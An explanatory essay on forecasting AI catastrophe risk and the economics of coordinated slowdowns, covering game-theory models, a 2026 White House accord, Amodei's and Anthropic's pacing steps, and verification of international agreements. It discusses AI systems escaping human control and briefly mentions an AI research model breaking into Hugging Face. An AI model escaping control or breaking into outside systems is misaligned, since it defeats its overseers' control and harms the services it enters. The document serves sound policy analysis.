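In Grace's survey of AI researchers, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), some people named the year by which an event would have a given chance of happening, and others gave the chance that it would happen by a given year. Both questions should produce the same forecast, but answers to the fixed-year question tend to imply later dates.

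The way a question is asked can have an enormous effect on estimates of small probabilities. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates for the chance of human extinction this century as a percentage, the median answer was a few per cent. When it asked for odds of "1 in X" and gave examples of other unlikely events, the median was below one in a million. A survey's "5%" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of question produced it.

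Readers can also misread a forecast question. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a figure of 23% for very rapid AI progress by 2030, but the question was what share of the panel would say in 2030 that this scenario best matched what had happened. Someone who felt sure of slower progress but expected a quarter of the panel to disagree would have answered 25%. The institute corrected its report after readers pointed out the error, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*.

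Better wording would not remove all the disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) found that differences between experts made up only about half the total variation in the panel's forecasts. The other half was each expert's own uncertainty, so knowing which expert to trust would still leave much of the uncertainty.

### Which date comes first?

A small model shows how disagreement about control affects the chance that capability comes first. All its numbers are invented. Suppose the two dates are independent, and that each is equally likely to arrive in any given month, however long people have already waited. (This is an exponential distribution.) Let $a$ be one divided by the average wait for capability, and $c$ one divided by the average wait for control. At any moment the chances of the two arriving next are in the ratio of $a$ to $c$, so the chance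 that capability comes first is

$$\frac{a}{a+c}.$$

Three experts agree on how long capability will take but expect control to take an average of 1.5, 6 and 20 years respectively. The table shows the chance that capability arrives before control if capability takes 3 years on average, and if a slowdown doubles that to 6.

| Average wait for control | Capability in 3 years | Capability in 6 years |
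|---|---|---|
| 1.5 years | 33% | 20% |
| 6 years | 67% | 50% |
| 20 years | 87% | 77% |
| **Average of the three** | **62%** | **49%** |
| Average with a fourth expert who says "never" | 72% | 62% |

The three experts disagree widely about how likely capability is to come first, but much less about how much the slowdown would help. The slowdown lowers their estimates by 13, 17 and 10 percentage points. People deciding whether to slow down need to know how much it would help, so the disagreement about which comes first may matter less than it seems.

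If an expert says control will "never" arrive, $c$ is zero and capability is certain to come first. With equal weights, that one expert keeps the average chance across the four experts above 25%, however long a slowdown lasts. Averaging the experts' waits instead of their chances would give an infinite wait for control and a 100% chance that capability comes first. Asking such an expert for the probability of "never" is more useful. An expert who gives "never" a 10% chance, and otherwise expects control in six years, puts the chance of capability coming first at 70%.

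The assumption that the dates are independent is doubtful, because the same AI systems could automate and speed up both kinds of research. If AI speeds up both equally, the dates move closer together but the chances in the table stay the same.

A slowdown can also lose its benefit if safety researchers need more capable models to make progress, because it then delays control too. If capability and control both take twice as long, the average stays at 62%. In the extreme case, researchers can achieve full control only with help from an AI that could already escape their control, so capability always comes first.

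**Why 62% is not the chance of catastrophe.** Capability coming first only opens a dangerous period, which people might get through safely. If the hazard during it has a constant rate of $h$ per year, the chance of a catastrophe before control is

$$\frac{a}{a+c}\times\frac{h}{h+c}.$$

If the capability arrives in 3 years and the hazard $h$ is 0.12 a year, or about 1% a month, the three experts' chances are 5%, 28% and 61%, which average 31%. If careful use cuts the hazard to a tenth of that, the average falls to 7%, but the 62% doesn't change.

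### Deciding without agreement

Governments and companies have to decide what to do before experts agree, even if they decide to do nothing. They could act on the average forecast, guard against the worst case, or prefer choices they can reverse.

**Acting on the average** forecast takes every expert into account and lets decision-makers compare costs with benefits, but the decision can depend on which average they use. Suppose extra testing costs 10 units and would halve the chance of a catastrophe that costs 1,000. Testing is then worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe without it is above 2%. If one expert says 20% and another says 0.1%, their ordinary average is 10%, which favours testing. The geometric mean of their odds gives a probability of 1.6%, which does not.

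Sometimes the dispute doesn't affect the decision. Both experts should want the test if it costs only 0.4 units, or if it costs the original amount but a catastrophe costs 100,000 units, which makes the threshold 0.02%. One sceptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's study similarly argued that a 1% and a 25% chance of most of humanity dying call for the same policy response. That is true of precautions that sacrifice little, but it is less convincing for a long halt to AI development, which might delay medical treatments and would be far more beneficial if the risk were 25%.

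**Guarding against the worst case** means choosing the policy whose worst plausible outcome is least bad. This is appealing when the worst outcome is extinction, and it doesn't require anyone to agree on probabilities, but somebody still has to decide which outcomes are plausible. If one expert thinks control is impossible, the rule may forbid building advanced AI at all. People who want the United States to race can use the same rule to argue for going faster, because their worst case is a permanent dictatorship armed with superintelligence.

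**Preferring reversible choices** lets people change course as they learn more. A company that holds a model back can release it next month, but it can't recall one that has escaped. Anthropic made such a choice when it restricted the release of Mythos. The rule is most useful when waiting does little harm and is likely to bring new evidence, such as a test result. It helps less when a government thinks a rival's lead would be permanent, because falling behind then looks irreversible too.

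For most decisions about a single model, it seems best to start with how easily the decision could be reversed, because people with very different forecasts can accept a short delay to answer a specific question. Larger decisions require some estimate of how much they would reduce the risk.

In a 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. There are no past cases to count and no tested theory to calculate from, and nobody can check whether a forecaster is good at predicting something so rare. They worried that governments would treat guesses as measurements and impose costly restrictions based on them.

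*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) makes a related criticism, that a single probability hides how much evidence is behind it. Suppose you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. You might put the chance of rolling a star at one in three, but the evidence guarantees only one star in six sides and allows as many as four. Similarly, an expert who says the chance of a catastrophe is 25% might have plenty of evidence on both sides or almost none on either. Lohn therefore recommends also asking experts how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. Experts would still be guessing when they answered these questions, as Lohn acknowledges, but policymakers could see how much of a forecast came from ignorance.

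Defenders of forecasting reply that decision-makers can't avoid judging how likely things are. A government that lets a company deploy a system has in effect decided that the risk is low enough, even if no one wrote down a number. Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting?* (2026), which reports on a discussion with Tetlock, says that stated likelihoods are useful whenever people must act under uncertainty, provided the estimates are updated as new information arrives. A written number also makes it easier to see where people disagree.

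Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest against policies that depend on a particular number. If a ban is justified at a 5% risk of extinction but not at 0.5%, current forecasts can't support it, because rewording a question can change the answer by more than that. But a rule that a company must show evidence of control before it deploys a more capable system can be justified without such a precise estimate, as long as the danger is plausible and the evidence is worth the effort of producing it.

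## Can rivals slow down together?

A company that waits for evidence that its AI can be controlled may lose ground to rivals that don't wait. In the autumn of 2026, economists published two models of when competitors would still slow down and how much safer a shared limit could make everyone. That same autumn, American companies and the US government began to try some restraint.

### When restraint pays

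*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, representing progress in alignment research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed fraction $g$ of full speed. There is no danger while both companies are at or below the threshold. If either is above it, both face a risk of disaster that depends on how far the leader is above it. A disaster would permanently end both companies' profits.

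Developing at full speed raises a company's own profits at a rate $\alpha$ and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate $\beta$. Suppose both companies are exactly at the threshold. Each can pace, developing only as fast as the threshold rises, or race at full speed. If both race, each company's progress partly cancels out the other's, so their profits grow faster than under pacing by only $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$. A company that paces while its rival races gives up a larger amount of profit growth, $(1-g)\alpha$. Their choice depends on how the hazard of racing compares with these two amounts.

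Suppose, using invented figures, that $\alpha$ is 40% a year, $\beta$ is 20% a year and $g$ is one half, and that the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. The two cutoffs are then 10% and 20% a year.

If the hazard is below 10% a year, the companies race. Both expect to earn more by racing than by pacing, even allowing for the profits they would lose in a disaster, so they have no reason to make an agreement. But they count only their own profits. A hazard of just under 10% a year means about a 63% chance of disaster within a decade, which most other people would find intolerable.

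Between 10% and 20%, both companies would be better off pacing, but racing is also an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh give an example, with different numbers, of a company that has a slight lead. Its future profits are worth 0.345 on their scale if it races, 0.370 if it paces and its rival does the same after catching up, and 0.340 if it paces but the race resumes once the rival catches up. The leader therefore slows down only if it expects its rival to do the same. Each company can encourage the other to keep pacing by threatening to race permanently if the other ever breaks the agreement.

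Above 20%, racing is no longer an equilibrium. Even if its rival never slows down, the leader would rather stay at the threshold and avoid the danger for a while than keep its lead.

But a high hazard doesn't always produce restraint. If the leader is already far above the threshold, safety would take so long to catch up that the companies race on. Pacing is therefore easier to start early. Faster safety research also helps. In the invented example, the cutoffs fall to 5% and 10% if the threshold rises at three quarters of full speed.

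**Hidden capability.** Secrecy weakens the threat to race. If a company's rival learns about a new capability only when the company deploys it, the company can race in secret and build up a lead before the rival responds. With the invented figures, a discount rate of 30% a year and a hazard of 15%, pacing lasts only if companies can hide their progress for no more than about three years. If the hazard is 11%, barely above the lower cutoff, the limit is about six months. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies could benefit from letting outside evaluators such as METR track their unreleased models.

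The model assumes that companies can see where the safety threshold is, which nobody can do for AI today. It also assumes that the threshold rises at the same speed whatever the companies do, although Amodei thinks safety researchers need capable AI models to study. In the version with secrecy, a hidden AI model is harmless until its owner deploys it, unlike the AI research model that broke into Hugging Face.

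### What a common limit could achieve

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan estimates how much companies would gain by slowing down together. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies divide their computing power between customers, safety research and capability research. The hazard at time $t$ is

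$$\lambda(t)=\left[h(F)+k(F)\,\dot F\right]e^{-S(t)}.$$

Here $F$ is capability, which goes from 0 to 1 over the takeoff period, and $\dot F$ is how fast it is rising. The first term, $h(F)$, is the danger of using a system of that capability, which builds up every month. The second, $k(F)\,\dot F$, is the danger of training a more capable system whose properties nobody knows yet. $S$ is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers. A year of safety research at the baseline rate cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been.

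If rivals slow down, they spend more months with dangerous systems, but they also know more about safety when they reach each new level. In Gan's main example, the extra knowledge matters far more than the extra time.

| Who sets the pace | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four companies race | 15 months | 81% |
| Three companies race | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies race | 28 months | 53% |
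| Three companies, no reward for arriving early | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on the delay | 69 months | 5.8% |

The common rule sets the same limit on capability research for every company, at the level best for them as a group. It cuts this research from 50% of their computing power to 0.06%.

Without a common rule, companies race for two reasons. Each considers only a third of the hazard it creates, because the other two companies bear the rest. A one-year head start also multiplies a company's odds of commercial leadership by 2.5. Under a common rule, all three companies arrive together, so their odds don't change.

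The share of the danger that comes from the contest for leadership depends on which cause Gan removes first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction achieved by the common rule. If each company first has to count all the hazard it creates, the chance falls to 33%, and the contest accounts for only the remaining 39% of the reduction. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for about 65% and the harm that falls on others for about 35%. The order matters because the two causes reinforce each other, since a company that ignores two thirds of the danger will hurry for a much smaller prize.

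One company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three cut its research to 0.06% and the others didn't react, about two thirds of the original hazard would remain, and the chance of catastrophe would still be about 61%. In the model, the other two also slow down somewhat, from 50% to 35%, which lowers the chance of catastrophe to 57%. That is about 27% of the improvement from a common rule. A voluntary promise by all three to go slowly would not hold, because each would gain by speeding up again. That result assumes that companies choose their speed only once. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, they can respond when a rival breaks its promise, so some agreements last.

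If every company published each discovery immediately, none could get ahead, which would remove the incentive to race. Each company's research would also help all of them reach the goal sooner and add to a danger they all shared, so each would weigh the benefit of speed against the whole risk. The companies would then slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, they would publish late or keep some research private, and foreign rivals could read whatever they published. Publication could also help people misuse dangerous discoveries.

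**Where the numbers come from.** Gan's figures are illustrations, not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which favours a long slowdown. So does a 40% chance of catastrophe under strict safety assessments, which Gan treats as the result of a 12-month pause in order to calculate how quickly safety research reduces the danger. Gan then sets the strength of the contest so that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research. Changing these assumptions changes the results:

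| Assumption changed | Chance if companies race | Chance under a common rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 5.8% |
| Much lower danger at full speed | 25% | 3.8% |
| Safety research a quarter less productive | 89% | 7.4% |
| Safety research twice as productive | 44% | 3.5% |
| Contest half as decisive | 49% | 5.8% |

With the lower danger in the second row, the contest explains an average of 44% of the gap instead of 65%. If the takeoff period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, companies don't choose the research share that Gan assumed, however strong the contest is.

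The common rule does well in every row, but all the rows assume that safety researchers keep learning at a steady rate while capability hardly increases. That is doubtful if they need more capable models to study. If they learned nothing, slowing down would only mean spending longer with dangerous systems, and even a common rule would not slow anyone down.

### What companies have done so far

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it asks companies that train and deploy frontier models for four layers of checks:

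1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use.
2. An internal team that makes sure those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the other three layers and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as finished (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

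The accord also sets no limit on speed, so Gan does not expect it to slow the race. Its audits might still lead companies to do more safety research. In Gan's model, raising that research from 5% to 25% of computing power lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%. Companies respond by racing faster, which cancels part of the benefit. With the same amount of safety research and a common rule, the chance is 4.1%. The audits could also make restraint easier by revealing hidden progress, as Fudenberg and Koh describe, but the accord does not require companies to publish the findings.

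Amodei had proposed a broader plan earlier that month, in three steps. Every frontier company would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with government help where the law was an obstacle. Democratic governments would also seek agreements they could verify with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon voiced support for pacing, according to Fudenberg and Koh, though that doesn't stop their companies from racing.

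In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei set out five principles for an American law. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, quotes the details:

- **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would have to test frontier models.
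- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them.
- **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.
- **Pacing the frontier.** The government could block the training or deployment of models that reached certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

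Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas. Mowshowitz, who had criticised Anthropic's draft bill on this point, strongly agrees. Lifland supports the first three principles but would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research than judge each model's safety. Officials can measure computing power, while experts often disagree about whether a model is safe.

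Anthropic also slowed down on its own. It postponed pretraining its next model, the initial stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January, so that it could improve the model's alignment and better protect it from theft. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company moved more than 100 technical employees off capability work. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that it will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones. These steps were in addition to its pause in releasing new frontier models to the public.

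*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the six-week pause in pretraining "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland estimates that the pause postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. Both could be right. The pause may erase much of Anthropic's lead but barely delay the field, because Anthropic's research continues and its rivals can keep training.

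Lifland's estimate also measures only the effect on the capability date. Anthropic delayed the model mainly to make it safer, and the staff it moved to safety work could bring the control date closer.

The 14-day wait may slow progress more than the one-time pretraining delay, because it would apply to every new frontier model. Lifland expects a 14-day wait throughout the takeoff period to postpone fully automated AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates are very uncertain, and the estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers even small improvements.

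### National rules or an international agreement?

A national law could slow all American companies at once. The companies may not be able to legally agree to slow down by themselves, because American courts normally treat an agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal, and a joint decision to delay better products could look like one. Such agreements can do harm. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the country's largest car makers, accusing them of conspiring to hold back equipment that would reduce exhaust pollution. The car makers settled without a trial.

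Courts are more lenient towards agreements on technical standards, weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. Gan thinks regulators could distinguish safety standards and limits on research from deals over prices or output, but notes that even the regular meetings promised in the accord may raise legal concerns. Companies would face less legal risk if Congress set the limit, since they would be obeying a law rather than making a deal with each other.

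The United States can slow down alone for only about as long as its lead lasts, unless Americans are willing to lose that lead. Amodei estimates that it is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. In Gan's main example, a 12-month delay lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%, but the full common rule delays the end of the takeoff period by 51 months. If those figures are right, more than half of the benefit depends on China's cooperation.

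Lifland reaches a similar conclusion because he thinks many years of slowdown are necessary. The AI Futures Project's "Plan A" is an international agreement to slow AI development, reached before any serious domestic regulation. Lifland would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, the United States would turn to "Plan B", resuming as slowly as it could without losing and looking for ways to slow China down. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* accepts that domestic rules may have to come first.

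A pause before negotiations would be a believable signal because it would use up the United States' lead. But the United States would be giving up that lead before it knew whether China would agree. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader's pause produces lasting restraint only if the follower stops after catching up. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

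If rivals agreed to slow down, each would need evidence that the other was keeping the agreement. Inspectors could track advanced chips, which very few companies can make, and check how much computing power each training run used. They would find it harder to detect research that needs little computing power, or chips that a country made in secret.

Some arms control agreements are easier to verify than others. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles and inspected each other's bases to confirm it. The 1972 treaty against biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it. AI falls between these cases, since satellites can photograph a data centre but can't show what its chips are computing.

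Negotiators can also limit an agreement to what they can check. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections for underground nuclear tests, so together with Britain they banned tests everywhere else. An AI agreement could limit the largest training runs and leave smaller experiments alone. But as methods improved, smaller runs could become dangerous too, and governments would have to keep lowering the limit.

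If an agreement collapsed, the race could resume at a faster pace, because countries would probably have kept building data centres. In Gan's example, computing power doubles every six months, so after a two-year halt companies would have 16 times as much and could advance about four times as fast. They would be safer than before only if researchers had used the two years well.

So far the United States and China have taken only a small step. When Xi Jinping visited in September 2026, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline may stop a misunderstanding from becoming a crisis, but it doesn't slow either country down. Days after the announcement, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump did not want to go further. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their own hotline in June 1963, less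 than two months before they signed the nuclear test ban. But the Cuban missile crisis had badly frightened their leaders the year before, and no AI incident has yet had that effect on Trump and Xi.

A catastrophe would also affect other countries. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* proposes a United Nations process on verification and an international body that could restrict the most dangerous systems. Such a body would be more legitimate than a deal between two powers, but it could achieve little unless both powers accepted its authority.

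### The case against pacing

Some critics expect pacing to protect the companies that are already ahead. Fudenberg and Koh cite the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, whose firm backs AI start-ups, as examples. Smaller companies have some reason to be suspicious. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that they were unhappy with a voluntary framework from a White House meeting with the largest companies in August. Some proposed rules apply only to companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million, but start-ups doubt that this spares them the extra costs, according to the legal site Lawfare.

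The effect depends on the kind of rule. Audits and licences favour large companies, which can easily afford them. A limit on how fast frontier AI can advance restrains the leaders first and gives others time to catch up, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the follower keeps racing while the leader waits. But safety and competition can also conflict. In Gan's model, the danger rises with the number of companies, so a policy that kept newcomers out could make AI safer while giving a few companies more power over prices and politics.

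Another objection is that pacing would give China the lead. People who fear that a Chinese victory would mean permanent dictatorship find this decisive. Mowshowitz replies that the United States has other ways to slow China down, and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei wants to keep limits on chip exports while seeking an agreement on safety. The objection is strongest against an American slowdown that lasts for years without an agreement, which neither Amodei nor Lifland proposes.

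Slowing down could also delay great benefits. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If Amodei is right, even a one-year delay would mean that some people die of diseases that AI could have cured in time.

Counting only people alive today, delaying advanced AI by a year would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points. This rough estimate compares the more than 8 billion deaths from extinction with the 30 million additional deaths a year's delay would cause if advanced AI could, very optimistically, prevent half of the world's roughly 60 million annual deaths as soon as it arrived.

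On these assumptions, someone who thinks the total risk is 0.1% should reject the delay, because even removing all the risk would not justify it. Someone who thinks the risk is 25% should accept the delay if it removed a sixtieth of that risk. To be justified, each further year of delay would have to reduce the risk by another 0.4 percentage points, which becomes harder once researchers have solved the easier problems.

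The calculation probably exaggerates the harm of waiting, because people would keep the AI they already have. Doctors and scientists could still use existing models while companies developed new ones more slowly, and they could get some of the computing power that companies no longer used for capability research.
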